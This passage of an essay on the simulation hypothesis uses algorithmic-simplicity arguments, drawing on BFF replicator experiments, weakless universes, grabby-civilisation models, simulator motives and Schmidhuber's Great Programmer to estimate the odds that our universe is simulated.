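The best experiments on how replicators begin use computer code instead of grids. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. The programs use a language called BFF, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions and most of the rest do nothing. In each round, the computer joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program for a limited number of steps, then separates the halves and returns them to the soup. Since code and data share the same string, a running program can overwrite itself and its partner. The setup includes no reward for copying or any other behaviour.

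In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, because a soup full of copies shrinks much more than a random one. They then tested whether the first replicator had been present at the start. When they stopped runs after 128 rounds, only 0.3 percent showed a takeover, compared with 22 percent when they had planted one working replicator. When they removed all random mutation and used a fixed sequence of pairings, about half of the long runs still produced a takeover. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

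A follow-up by some of the same researchers has undercut that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that checks whether an individual program still copies itself after several generations, so they could measure when the first replicator appears, even if it never takes over. They compared the soup with methods in which programs never interact:

| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
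|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, byte values as common as in soups close to a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random strings, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Plain random sampling was only about six times slower than the soup, and sampling from a better mixture of bytes was much faster. The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions to matching points in the two programs. The researchers used their knowledge of the language to choose this mixture, so the fastest result doesn't show what an undirected process would achieve. Methods that changed only a small fraction of the bytes at a time were also faster than the soup if they used a suitable mixture. The soup was still necessary for replicators to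 spread. When Knierim and colleagues prevented programs from combining copied fragments beyond a certain level of complexity, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

For the simulation argument, this makes the first step, getting a replicator, look easier and the second step, getting from replicators to intelligence, look harder. One random BFF string in 29 million is a replicator, so finding one takes about 25 bits of luck, which any reasonably large universe can supply. But the 2024 results had suggested that interacting programs might be unusually good at building complicated things, which would have been some reason to expect further progress towards intelligence. Knierim and colleagues no longer regard interaction in BFF as an unusually powerful way to search, or as a good model of how organisms combine their genes. They think biology does use recombination very effectively,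 and that finding a good computational version of it is still an open problem.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did see further changes after replicators first took over. In a soup based on the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, early replicators often formed groups of coexisting variants, until others with a more efficient copying method replaced them. This is a kind of evolution, but these replicators are very far from anything that could build a computer and wonder about other universes.

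The shortest laws weren't the most productive either. The researchers tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can still perform any computation. Their shortest replicator in it was 60 bytes long, so they devised a variant that allows one of 25 bytes. Replicators planted in either soup often took over quickly, but none appeared from random starts after billions of executions. A particular 25-byte string is one of 2²⁰⁰ possibilities, so this is unsurprising unless there are an enormous number of equivalent replicators. In another language, Forth, a single instruction could copy itself, and replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. Replicators seem to arise more easily when the shortest possible one is short, and making the laws shorter can make it longer.

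BFF has copying built in, since two of its ten instructions copy a byte from one place to another. A program for this universe must also contain an interpreter, a rule for pairing strings and a source of pseudorandom numbers. This program is presumably much shorter than one for our physics if Hutter is roughly right, but it may not be if our laws can be written in a few hundred bits.

### Universes closer to our own

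We can also look for a simpler host by removing something from our own physics. In *A Universe Without Weak Interactions*, Harnik, Kribs and Perez designed a universe without the weak force, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay and helps the Sun fuse hydrogen. They kept gravity, electromagnetism, the strong nuclear force and four matter particles (the electron and the up, down and strange quarks). They also reduced the ratio of ordinary matter to light to about a hundredth of ours, which leaves plenty of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) after the big bang. Stars can burn deuterium without the weak force, and according to their calculations, some would last for billions of years and produce elements up to iron.

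Harnik and colleagues call this universe habitable, but their definition requires only long-lived stars, large-scale structure and a plausible way to make and scatter heavy elements. They did not study planets or the origin of life, although they knew of no insurmountable obstacle to either.

*Problems in a weakless universe* (Clavelli and White, 2006) argues that life in a universe without the weak force would be short of oxygen. Most of our oxygen comes from massive stars that explode when their cores collapse, and those explosions depend on the weak force. The other type of supernova supplies less than about 1 percent. Ordinary matter would also be scarce, so gas would cool a hundred times more slowly and stars would not begin to form for 10 to 100 billion years. Rocky planets would have no radioactive heating and would lose their internal heat in about a billion years. The paper concludes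 that life is at least 100 times less likely in such a universe than in ours.

Grohs, Howe and Adams (2018), in *Universes without the Weak Force*, are more optimistic and judge such a universe potentially habitable. They found that almost all the free neutrons, which never decay without the weak force, join with protons to form deuterium before any stars appear. This delays star formation but doesn't prevent it. They agree that oxygen would be scarce at first, but expect later generations of stars to make it by other reactions.

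A factor of 100 is small for the odds of simulation because it corresponds to less than 7 bits. The particle physics of the universe without the weak force has about six constants, while ours has about 20. If each constant takes 20 bits to specify, removing the weak force saves around 280 bits, which would far more than offset the shortage of oxygen.

That saving may not be real. Harnik and colleagues point out that their universe is equivalent to one in which the weak force exists but one of its mass parameters is so large that the force has no effect at ordinary energies. Described that way, it has the same laws as ours with different constants. The weak force might also follow from a deeper, shorter theory, in which case removing it would take extra bits. Similarly, relativity makes magnetism a consequence of electricity, so a universe with electricity but no magnetism would not be simpler,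 although a physicist in the early nineteenth century might have thought so.

A less exotic candidate is a universe with our equations but constants that have fewer digits. A direct description of our universe has to give each constant accurately enough to match our measurements, but a host's constants only have to permit life. Grohs and colleagues cite work suggesting that large ranges of values are habitable when several constants vary together. If each of 20 constants could be three digits shorter, the host's laws would be about 200 bits shorter than ours, and intelligence would be about as likely to arise there as here. This is perhaps the safest example of a simpler inhabited universe, provided that our constants don't have a short description we haven't found. It doesn't help the simulation argument by itself, because anyone there who wanted to simulate us would have to supply the missing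 digits. If they chose the digits at random, their chance of getting all 200 bits right would be 2⁻²⁰⁰, which exactly cancels the higher probability that the host gets from its shorter laws.

Removing a dimension of space seems like another obvious simplification. Scargill (2019), in *Existence of Life in 2 + 1 Dimensions*, examines two standard arguments that a universe with two dimensions of space could not contain life. One is that under general relativity, masses there don't attract each other locally, so planets couldn't orbit stars. Scargill replaces general relativity with a theory in which a single field carries gravity, and shows that this theory allows stable circular orbits. The theory also produces a singularity at the centre of each mass, with no horizon to hide it. Scargill calls this undesirable and offers the theory only as a proof of principle.

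The other reason is that nerve fibres in a plane can't cross. Scargill therefore looks for networks without crossings that share features of real brains, such as dense local clusters joined by short paths, and describes families of networks that have some of these features. This removes an objection to two-dimensional brains but doesn't show that such networks would evolve. Sending signals would also be harder than in our universe, because a flash of light in two dimensions leaves a lingering trail. Scargill thinks living things might find a way around this, but sees no clear way to test the idea.

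The laws are also unlikely to be shorter. Writing a 2 instead of a 3 for the number of dimensions saves at most a bit or two, and the new theory of gravity adds a new field and new constants. General relativity is unusually compact for what it explains, so a substitute with these additions could easily be longer.

### How a simpler universe can run a more complex one

A universe can simulate one with more complicated laws if both meet certain conditions, as Wolpert (2024) proves in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, must be able to carry out the dynamics of the simulated universe. The host universe must be able to behave as any Turing machine, given the right initial conditions. The host can then simulate the other universe by starting in a state that makes it behave as the machine that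 computes that universe's dynamics.

Neither condition requires the laws to be a particular length. An unlimited Game of Life grid meets the second condition, so it can simulate our physics if a Turing machine can, even if our laws take a thousand times as many bits to write down as the Game of Life's rules.

Wolpert also proves that a universe meeting both conditions can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. The proof relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows that a program can use its own complete description. The simulated universe contains another copy of the computer, which runs another simulation, and so on without end. The simulating and simulated universes have identical laws, so the simplicity gap between them is zero.

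These results require unlimited memory. Wolpert's computer begins with a finite memory but can extend it as often as needed. A Game of Life grid of a trillion cells follows the same rules as an infinite one but has far too few cells to hold the 10¹²² qubits of our observable universe. A conventional computer that stored the general state of that many qubits directly would need exponentially more memory still. Having this much memory barely lowers a universe's probability under the universal prior, since even a grid 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells wide has a short description.

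Wolpert says he establishes only that such simulations are logically possible. He does not ask whether known physics would allow one, and he doubts that probabilities for whole universes have a clear meaning. His second condition also leaves open where the right initial conditions come from. The host's program can't contain the text of our laws without losing its advantage, so the inhabitants would have to build the computer and write the program themselves.

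## How much matter intelligent beings would control and spend on simulating us

Beings who can build a computer may still control very little of their universe, or have no use for simulations. The controlled share c measures how much they control, and the simulation share b measures how much they spend on simulations. Halving either one subtracts one bit in the odds formula. We can use astronomy and geometry to work out something about how far life spreads, but we have to rely mostly on arguments about motives to predict what it does with the matter it controls.

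### How far civilisations spread

The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues modelled the spread of civilisations through our universe in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They define loud civilisations as those that expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet ones as those that fail to do at least one of these. Their model of loud civilisations, which they call "grabby", has one parameter for the speed of expansion and two for how often such civilisations appear as the universe ages. They estimate each parameter to within about a factor of four. The model is meant to explain why humans seem to have arrived early in the history of the universe. New civilisations can find the universe empty only if they appear before grabby ones have filled it.

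A simplified model, which is original working and not theirs, shows how c changes over time. Suppose civilisations appear at a constant rate λ per unit of volume, spread in all directions at speed v and never die out, and that space itself doesn't expand. The controlled share at time t is then

c(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/T)⁴), where T = (3/(πλv³))^(1/4)

At a thirtieth of T, civilisations control about a millionth of the universe, which is the threshold in the rough list of premises. They control 6 percent at half of T, 63 percent at T, and all but a ten-millionth at twice T. If a universe lasts for many times T, civilisations therefore control almost all of it for most of its history. The fourth power comes from three dimensions of space and one of time, and it limits how much the rarity of life matters. If civilisations appear 10,000 times less often, T is only ten times longer.

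Our empty sky is only weak evidence that c is small in our own universe. New civilisations can arise only in space that nobody has taken, and they would see a fast-expanding civilisation only shortly before it reached them. In the simplified model, others already control 16 percent of the universe, on average, when a new civilisation appears. If life has to pass through six very unlikely steps, the rate at which civilisations appear rises roughly as the fifth power of time, and the average becomes 37 percent. These figures assume that civilisations spread, so they can't show that any do, but they do show that seeing nobody is compatible with a large c.

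*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about what we infer from an empty sky. It accepts that civilisations which visibly use the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but argues that machines could expand while leaving only faint signs. It therefore recommends also searching for alien objects, for instance in images of the Moon.

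Quiet expansion may not help the simulation argument much, though, because a civilisation that nobody can see from afar probably isn't using most of a galaxy's matter. The asteroid belt contains about a billionth of the Solar System's mass. If machines spread to every star but used only a similar amount of rock at each, c would be at most 10⁻⁹ and the host would lose 30 bits. If they also dismantled the planets but left the stars alone, the host would lose about 10 bits.

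Only the product c × b matters, and it is the share of the host's matter that makes up simulating hardware. It therefore makes no difference whether a civilisation that collects all of a star's light counts as controlling the star. Counting the star raises c but lowers b by the same factor, because the star isn't running a simulation.

In our universe, a determined civilisation would have enough energy to cross between galaxies. A one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light has about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules of kinetic energy, and the Sun emits enough for a billion such probes in 36 seconds. Launching them and slowing them down at the other end would take far more, but even a million times as much would be about fourteen months of the Sun's output. The harder problem is probably building a probe that still works on arrival and can copy itself using materials it finds there.

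The accelerating expansion of the universe sets a firmer limit on how much one civilisation can control. A ship that left today at almost the speed of light could reach only about 5 percent of the volume of the observable universe, and one travelling at half that speed could reach less than 1 percent. But c includes the matter controlled by all civilisations. Together they could still fill most of the universe if they appear often enough that most regions are within reach of at least one.

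Civilisations also have to last, because the shares in the odds formula are averages over the host's whole history. If they fill a universe but hold it for only a thousandth of that history, the host loses 10 bits. Hanson and colleagues include persistence in their definition of a loud civilisation. That is reasonable for explaining what we see, but it means their model can't be used to estimate how likely persistence is.

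### Why these models transfer only loosely

Hanson and colleagues can fit their parameters to data because we know when we appeared and what our sky looks like. We have no such data about any other universe. The geometry partly carries over, with a different power of time if the number of dimensions differs. But the rate at which civilisations appear and the speed at which they travel depend on the host universe's physics.

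The answer could be very different in a universe like the Game of Life. If a self-copying pattern occurs in one place in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on a random grid, neighbouring occurrences are about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ cells apart. No pattern can spread faster than one cell per step, so filling the grid would take at least roughly 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps. Replicators have enough time for this because the grid doesn't expand and has no last step. They also can't run out of fuel, because the Game of Life has no law of conservation of energy. c eventually approaches 1 if the replicators can get through the debris around them and their descendants are intelligent. If the debris stops them, c stays close to zero forever.

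Uncertainty of this kind shouldn't go into the formula as a fraction. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that civilisations can fill the Game of Life, and that if they can, the odds of simulation are enormous. Their credence in simulation by such a grid should be about 10 percent, however large the simplicity gap is. Putting c = 0.1 into the formula would penalise the host by only 3.3 bits and could leave the credence close to 100 percent. Setting c = 0.1 would be right if a tenth of the grid were known to be inhabited.

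### The cost of a simulated history

Estimates of the share of resources spent on simulations usually start from the assumption that simulations need little computing power. The planet-sized computer in Bostrom's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* could run a million human histories every second, even at his highest estimate of the computation each one requires. If its owners used only a millionth of its capacity for this, they would still complete one history per second, or about 30 million per year.

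Much smaller machines would also be enough. Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting power and cooling equipment, that performs 10²¹ instructions per second. It could simulate between 10,000 and 10 million human brains, if one instruction is treated as one brain operation. The physicist Seth Lloyd's upper limit for a one-kilogram computer is 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, which is enough to simulate 500 trillion human histories every second. Nobody knows how to build a machine near that limit, and Bostrom doesn't rely on it.

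A tiny share of resources is enough for Bostrom's argument because he compares simulated histories with original ones, and each civilisation has only one original history. If a civilisation runs 30 million simulations, simulated people outnumber original people by 30 million to one, however much of the universe the computer takes up.

The simplicity argument depends instead on the share of the host's matter that runs our physics, so unused matter makes it less likely that we are simulated. Suppose the planet-sized computer has the mass of Jupiter, and the host contains as much ordinary matter as our observable universe. A millionth of the computer is then about 2 × 10⁻³² of the host's matter. Even if that millionth ran our physics for the host's whole history, the host's physics would have to be about 105 bits simpler than ours for us to be as likely to be simulated as not. A faster computer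 wouldn't help, because it would run more histories on the same matter.

That calculation assumes the simulation covers our whole universe. Bostrom's simulations contain little except minds, and this could make up for all 105 bits, but only if programs locate people by choosing evenly among all matter. If programs number observers instead, a small computer could again be enough. So Bostrom's estimates may still support the second premise, but only with an extra assumption about how a program locates us.

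The estimates also depend on our physics. *Vazza Overstates Constraints on Simulation* (2025) disputes an argument that energy limits make simulating our world impossible. The paper argues that something clearly has the energy to run the world we experience, but this proves little because our world may exist without a computer running it. It also objects that the limits rest on present-day physics. That objection is stronger if the host universe has different laws, because our energy limits needn't apply there. But Bostrom's estimates also assume our physics, so they can't show that simulation would take few resources in such a universe.

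### Motives for simulating a world like ours

The simulators in Bostrom's argument study their own ancestors. The inhabitants of a universe with different laws can't have that motive for simulating us, because we aren't their ancestors. They need some other reason to be interested in our physics.

Intelligent beings could have many reasons to run simulations. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* considers simulations that people run for research, entertainment or economic activity, or to manipulate or threaten others. Curiosity alone might be enough for a civilisation with a galaxy's worth of spare computers. But curiosity and entertainment give little reason to choose our physics, and a game designer might well prefer a more exciting world.

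The motive also affects how accurate the simulation would be. *Our Reality* proposes that our world is run by a paperclip maximiser, an imagined artificial intelligence that cares only about producing paperclips. If such a system simulated conscious beings, it would want them to have the same beliefs as unsimulated ones about whether they live in a simulation, and would use computing power to ensure it. Somebody who ran our world for entertainment would care much less if we found out we were simulated. The post uses this to explain why most of us believe we aren't. That belief gives some support to a research motive over entertainment, but it isn't evidence for simulation, since unsimulated people would share it.

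A more specialised motive for running simulations is to influence or trade with other civilisations by learning how they behave. Two civilisations in separate universes can't exchange messages or goods, but if each can predict the other, one might act in a way the other values, expecting the other to do the same. This is called acausal trade. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) applies a similar idea to power. If strong beings think they might be in a simulation that tests how they treat weaker ones, they have a selfish reason to be kind.

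Simulation may be an inefficient way to make such predictions. In the essay *Acausal normalcy*, the researcher Andrew Critch argues that two civilisations would do far better to write arguments or formal proofs about each other than to run simulations. If each simulated the other in full, every simulation would contain another, without end. A proof can refer to the other side's proof without this regress. Elsewhere, Critch uses a short program that prints 1002 to illustrate that prediction does not require simulation. Running the program in one's head would involve the number 501, but a reader can work out the output without ever thinking of that number.

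If proofs are enough, beings could take a great interest in us without creating anyone who has our experiences, and the trade motive would add nothing to b. Proofs probably work best for broad regularities, such as whether a civilisation will have a norm against stealing. There may be no shortcut to the details of a particular planet's history, so anyone who wanted those might have to run the simulation.

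### Simulations and vivaria

Critch's 2026 post *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* asks which moral norms a vast and varied population of civilisations would name if they were all trying to give the same answer. When the comments turned to whether someone is running our world, Critch thought it more likely that we live in a "vivarium" than in a simulation. He uses "simulation" for a computed world that is supposed to match some other world, and "vivarium" for one built as a home for new life, whether or not anything like it exists elsewhere. For example, he imagines using a 2040 laptop to create creatures with 13 tentacles that correspond to nothing he believes is real. He argued that there are many more possible vivaria than possible simulations, because a simulation has to match something.

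A commenter disagreed, arguing that our world seems to result from fairly simple laws, so other civilisations will reasonably believe that these laws describe a real part of the multiverse (the collection of all universes). According to the commenter, this gives them a strong practical reason to simulate that part, and nobody has a comparably strong reason to run a vivarium that resembles our world.

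Critch questioned the focus on reasons, since many things exist because of causes that aren't anyone's reasons, such as reproduction. He suggested that something that maximises the number of things that exist is a good candidate for what caused us. The response to whether such maximisers have enough weight in the universal distribution was to ask which universal distribution was meant. On this view, some distributions aren't coherent models of reality, because they are full of agents whose decisions would make the distribution describe reality wrongly. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether the maximisers have enough weight.

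The simulation share b counts computed worlds whether or not they match another world, so the odds formula does not depend on whether ours does. But the two positions have opposite effects on the selection probability q. If builders of vivaria choose freely among an enormous number of possible worlds, each world gets very little of their effort, and any given builder is less likely to have chosen ours. The commenter's argument raises q by giving beings a reason to concentrate on particular laws, an assumption the simplicity argument depends on.

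### Reasons to refuse

Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that advanced civilisations would be unwilling to run simulations with conscious inhabitants, because doing so could get them killed if they are simulated themselves. Simulated people may learn to run simulations of their own, whose inhabitants may do the same. Every level uses computing power from base reality, where it is presumably finite. Eventually someone will start a simulation that the underlying computers can't support. If the computers fail, everyone in the simulations may cease to exist, though people in base reality would lose only an experiment.

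A civilisation that doesn't know whether it is simulated therefore takes a risk by simulating others. Harris accepts that any one simulation is unlikely to cause the failure. But the people inside it may create many more, and beings closer to base reality may protect themselves by shutting down any world that starts running simulations. More efficient computing doesn't remove the danger, because a simulated civilisation can only measure the resources it seems to have. Harris builds on the work of the philosopher Preston Greene, who also applies the worry to physics experiments that test whether our world is a simulation.

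Humans often risk their own survival, as with nuclear weapons and climate change, but Harris argues that these are largely problems of collective action, in which each country gains by doing what harms everyone. A civilisation can refrain from running simulations without anyone else's cooperation. Harris adds that simpler simulations without conscious inhabitants could provide most of the same information about others.

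This seems to be a reason for caution, but it weakens the simplicity argument less than it weakens Bostrom's. The inhabitants of a very simple universe can measure how short their own laws are. If they accept the universal prior, they will find few universes with shorter laws that could contain their simulators, so they can be fairly confident that they live in base reality. The inhabitants of the hosts that contribute most to the simplicity argument therefore have the least reason for caution. Caution also has to be almost universal to make much difference. If those who control 99.9 percent of the matter in a host refuse to run simulations and the rest run them freely, the host's contribution falls by only about 10 bits.

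Harris also assumes that simulations multiply at each level, so that if we are simulated, we probably live many levels up. But if we count matter instead, each level has at most the share of the level below it, because the hardware that runs a simulation within a simulation is part of the hardware that runs the outer one. If every level devotes a thousandth of its matter to the next, the third level has a billionth of the host's matter.

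The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that we can say anything about the simulators' motives. In a 2026 blog post, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, he argues that most programs that generated experiences would generate poor, fragmented and chaotic ones. Ours are rich and coherent, which is some evidence that we aren't simulated. Schwarz questions whether we should assume that simulators would want coherent experiences. He adds that there may be no simulators, since random movements of matter in the outer universe could have assembled the computers.

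This objection implies a lower q in the odds formula. Chaotic simulations use up matter without producing our observations, so the more of them a host contains, the smaller the fraction of its matter that goes to simulating our physics. In the worst case, the computers form by chance. They would then simulate our laws no more often than coin tosses would produce them, and the host would lose its whole advantage. So the argument needs simulators with purposes, and Schwarz is right that nobody has shown what those purposes would be. In principle, the host's laws determine what evolves there and what it wants, but we can't work this out for even one simple universe.

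Schwarz also thinks simulation scenarios deserve a very low probability before any evidence, partly because they add a layer of reality that we can't observe. He compares this to supposing that a café is full of undetectable angels. A believer in the universal prior would reply, as they do to the objection about nesting, that a hypothesis should be less probable if its program is longer, not if it has more layers.

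### From an interest in civilisations to an interest in us

Suppose the commenter under Critch's post is right, and beings everywhere simulate universes because they think those universes are real. It seems natural for them to divide their effort according to how probable each universe is. This report's own calculation, below, shows that this would not be enough to make simulation the more likely explanation.

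Let W be the total prior weight of all inhabited universes. If every host divides its simulation effort among them in proportion to their weights, our physics gets q = 2⁻ᴷ⁰/W. Putting this into the odds formula gives, for each host,

2ᵈ × c × b × q = (2⁻ᴷᵁ/W) × c × b

The odds no longer depend on the length of our own laws. The term in brackets is the host's share of the total weight, and these shares add up to at most 1, so the combined odds from all hosts are at most a weighted average of c × b, which can't exceed 1. If civilisations typically control half of their universe and use a tenth of that for simulations, the odds that we are simulated are at most 1 to 20. Simpler hosts have more weight, but their inhabitants could also be interested in universes simpler than ours.

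The result assumes that simulators run whole universes and include universes like their own. They might skip their own kind, since they can study it by observing it directly. Skipping it makes a large difference only if one inhabited universe has most of the total weight. Suppose one has a thousand times the weight of all the others combined, its inhabitants simulate only the others, and c × b is one twentieth. Their simulations would then give every other universe, including ours, about 50 times the weight it has on its own.

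Otherwise, the simulators must be more interested in us than our prior weight would justify. The commenter thought it obvious that our simulators would want to study a civilisation that hasn't yet built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any mental work a human can). That period might determine what the civilisation later does with its universe, so anyone hoping to trade with it could have good reason to study the period. If simulators ran only the latest century of our 13.8-billion-year history, that century's share of the simulation would be 138 million times its share of a full run, which could save up to 27 bits. However, to start there they would have to specify Earth as it was a century ago, and that could easily take more bits than it saved.

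Simulators might also come to favor certain laws without reasoning about which universes are real. *Darwin's Simuniverses* suggests that programmers model simulated physics on their own, with improvements or random changes. Universes that produce further programmers then have descendants, so physical laws evolve somewhat as organisms do. This gives simulators a reason to choose laws that allow intelligent life, such as ours. But it also suggests that our simulators' laws would closely resemble ours, so the simplicity gap would be small. A long line of simulations could start from a very simple universe and gradually add complexity. However, specifying each random change would take as many bits as the change added to the laws, and each generation would have to run on part of the matter that runs the one before.

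## Whether intelligence can reach our physics more cheaply than a simple search

Simulators who divide their effort according to the prior weight of each universe can't be relied on to make simulation the likelier explanation of what we see. They have to pick out our physics more often than its weight would justify, and the third premise claims that intelligence makes this possible. To state it exactly, note that a selection probability of q costs the host log₂(1/q) bits, and that the matter which runs no simulations costs it log₂(1/(c × b)) bits. A single host therefore gives our physics more weight than the direct description does only if

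log₂(1/q) < d − log₂(1/(c × b))

If the gap is 20 bits and 1/1,024 of the host's matter runs simulations, the inhabitants must single out our laws with fewer than 10 bits. The direct description in this comparison is the shortest possible, so the inhabitants must beat every program that reaches our laws without them, including programs that search through possible laws or unpack a compressed version of ours. The calculations below are original unless attributed to a named author.

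The inhabitants can't meet the condition by adding random detail to their own laws. A program could contain the host's laws followed by instructions for turning them into ours. Those instructions must be at least about d bits long, or the program would be shorter than the shortest direct description of our laws. If the inhabitants toss a coin for each of those bits, q is at most about 2⁻ᵈ, which cancels the whole advantage of their shorter laws. The host whose constants have fewer digits than ours had this problem, and every other simpler host has it too, so the inhabitants need some reason to prefer our laws.

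### Running every possible universe

Simulators with no preference among universes could run them all. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a "Great Programmer" who lists all possible programs in alphabetical order and runs them in turns. The computer spends every second step on the first program, every second remaining step on the second, and so on. Some programs never finish, but later ones don't have to wait for them, so the computer eventually simulates every moment of every computable universe.

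In The Kurzweil Library's *In the beginning was the code*, Schmidhuber says that the best version of the program that does all this takes only ten lines. Most individual universes need much longer programs, because there are far fewer short programs than possible histories. A program that computes all universes therefore usually takes fewer bits than one that computes a single arbitrary universe. Schmidhuber finds it simpler, and so more attractive, to suppose that all universes are computed than that only ours is.

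As with any blind search, running every program doesn't make our observations more probable. If the Great Programmer gives each program of n bits a 2⁻ⁿ share of the computer, picking ours out takes as many bits as describing it directly. Host universes appear in the output in the same proportions as in the prior, so the odds of simulation versus base reality don't change either.

The Great Programmer doesn't have to be clever, and Schmidhuber remarks that he needn't even be able to recognise life in the universes he runs. Some of those universes contain Great Programmers of their own, who run all the universes again, in infinite chains. The inhabitants of a host universe could join such a chain by running all the universes too, but then their intelligence would play no part in selecting our laws.

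Suppose that our physics takes 200 bits to describe directly, which keeps the arithmetic simple although the real figure may be far larger. A host's physics takes 180 bits, and its inhabitants use 1/1,024 of its matter to run every program in order of length, with a share 2⁻ⁿ for each program of n bits. Our physics then gets a q of 2⁻²⁰⁰, and its weight as a simulation is

2⁻¹⁸⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻³⁹⁰

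The direct description has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. Specifying our laws takes the full 200 bits on both routes, and the simulation route takes another 190 to specify the host and the part of it that runs simulations. For this host to outweigh the direct description, q, the fraction of its simulations with exactly our laws, must exceed 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Adding more hosts doesn't raise the odds of simulation much. Let x be the average of c × b over all inhabited universes, weighted by the prior, and let W again be their total prior weight, which is at most 1. If they all run everything, the combined odds of simulation are W × x. If inhabited universes have a billionth of the total weight and use a twentieth of their matter for simulations, the odds are 1 to 20 billion. Chains of Great Programmers add almost nothing, because each further link multiplies the weight by W × x again.

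Simulators could also divide their computer's time less evenly among programs. In a two-symbol version of Schmidhuber's 1997 schedule, the program in position k gets 2⁻ᵏ of the steps. A 200-bit program is roughly number 2²⁰⁰ on the list, so its share would be 2 to the power of minus 2²⁰⁰, which is far less than 2⁻²⁰⁰. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a better schedule, which computes each universe as quickly as its fastest program would, apart from a constant factor. But no schedule that treats all programs of the same length alike can give a 200-bit program much more than 2⁻²⁰⁰ of the time, because it has to divide the time among about 2²⁰⁰ of them.

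*Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) raises the separate problem that a computer generating every possible universe would seem to need to be several times larger than the universe itself. This might stop the inhabitants of a small host universe from building one. But it isn't an objection to the short program, because the universal prior doesn't count the memory a program uses.

### Simulating only universes that contain life

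Most beings would presumably skip universes in which nothing happens. If they simulate only inhabited universes, in proportion to prior weight, the odds rise from W × x to x, as already derived for simulators who want to study other civilisations. The increase could be enormous, but x still can't exceed 1.

Schmidhuber does a closely related calculation for someone who asks which universe they are in. By Bayes' theorem, once they rule out the universes that don't contain them, the probability of each remaining universe is still proportional to its prior probability. Similarly, a filter for life on the host's computers removes lifeless universes without changing the proportions among the inhabited ones, so it doesn't make our physics more common relative to that of other inhabited universes.

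That result counted only one level of simulation. The simulated universes also contain life, and their inhabitants may run simulations of their own. If every level follows the same policy, the second level gives our physics x² times its direct weight, the third gives it x³, and the total is

x + x² + x³ + … = x / (1 − x)

When x is 1/20, the odds of simulation are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 20. The odds are even when x is 1/2, and 9 to 1 when x is 9/10. With a filter for life, simulation is therefore more likely than not only if inhabited universes, on average over their whole histories, use more than half their matter to run simulations.

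The nesting also has to go deep enough. With x at 0.6, the first two levels add up to 0.96, which is less than 1, so simulation is more probable only if there is a third level. A host with little memory may not have room for one.

A narrower preference can make the odds of simulation much higher. Suppose that simulators care only about universes with some further property, that ours has it, and that universes with this property have a fraction φ of the weight of all inhabited ones. If the simulators divide their effort among these universes in proportion to weight, the first level alone gives odds of x/φ. With x at 1/20 and φ at one in a million, the odds of simulation are 50,000 to 1. Simulation is more likely than not if the property is rarer, by weight, than matter used for simulation.

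An interest in civilisations that have just discovered electricity probably wouldn't lead simulators to our physics in particular, because many inhabited universes may contain such a civilisation at some point. The simulators would have to be interested in something unusual about our laws or history.

Many simulators would also have to share the same preference. If only a share r of all simulation effort follows it, the odds fall to x × r/φ. If civilisations have different preferences, and preferences for each kind of universe are exactly as common as universes of that kind, then r equals φ and the odds return to x. For example, a million equally weighted hosts that each favour a different one-in-a-million kind of universe give the same odds as a million hosts with no preference.

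The inhabitants of a single host need an even more selective preference than the inhabitants of all the hosts together. In the example with 180-bit laws, they must concentrate on a set of universes in which ours has at least a thousandth of the weight. Our physics has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the set can have a weight of at most about 2⁻¹⁹⁰. If the inhabitants of many other hosts share the preference, the hosts' weights add up and the set can have a much larger weight.

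### A search program without minds

If simulators can select universes by some property, a program might be able to do the same without any simulators. It would need a loop to generate universes and a test to discard those without the property. *Introducing the Computable Universe* describes a suggestion of this kind by Stephen Wolfram, who studies simple programs as possible models of physics. He proposes running candidate universes in order of size, checking each one, and running those that look complex for longer, in the hope that one eventually shows the physical properties of ours.

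A person might do the checking in Wolfram's version, but a computer could apply a crude test by measuring how much the output compresses. A dead universe compresses to almost nothing and random noise hardly compresses, so a program could keep the universes that compress to somewhere in between.

The host and the search program both start from the property and then have to pick our physics out of the universes that have it. If both choose in proportion to weight, this last step costs them the same number of bits and drops out of the comparison. The remaining costs are

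host: KU + log₂(1/(c × b × r))

search program: length of the loop + length of the test

where r is now the share of this host's simulation effort that follows the preference. If r is 1, the host in the example takes 180 + 10 = 190 bits. If the loop takes 40 bits, the host is the shorter route only when the test takes more than 150. Should only a thousandth of the host's simulations follow the preference, the test must take more than 160. The length of our own laws makes no difference to which is shorter.

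When the search program is shorter, we are more likely to be in base reality than in the host's simulation. The search program counts as a direct description of our laws because it doesn't rely on anyone's decision to simulate us, so K0 can't be longer than the shortest such program. Finding a good test would therefore show that our laws have a shorter direct description than we thought, and that the simplicity gap is smaller.

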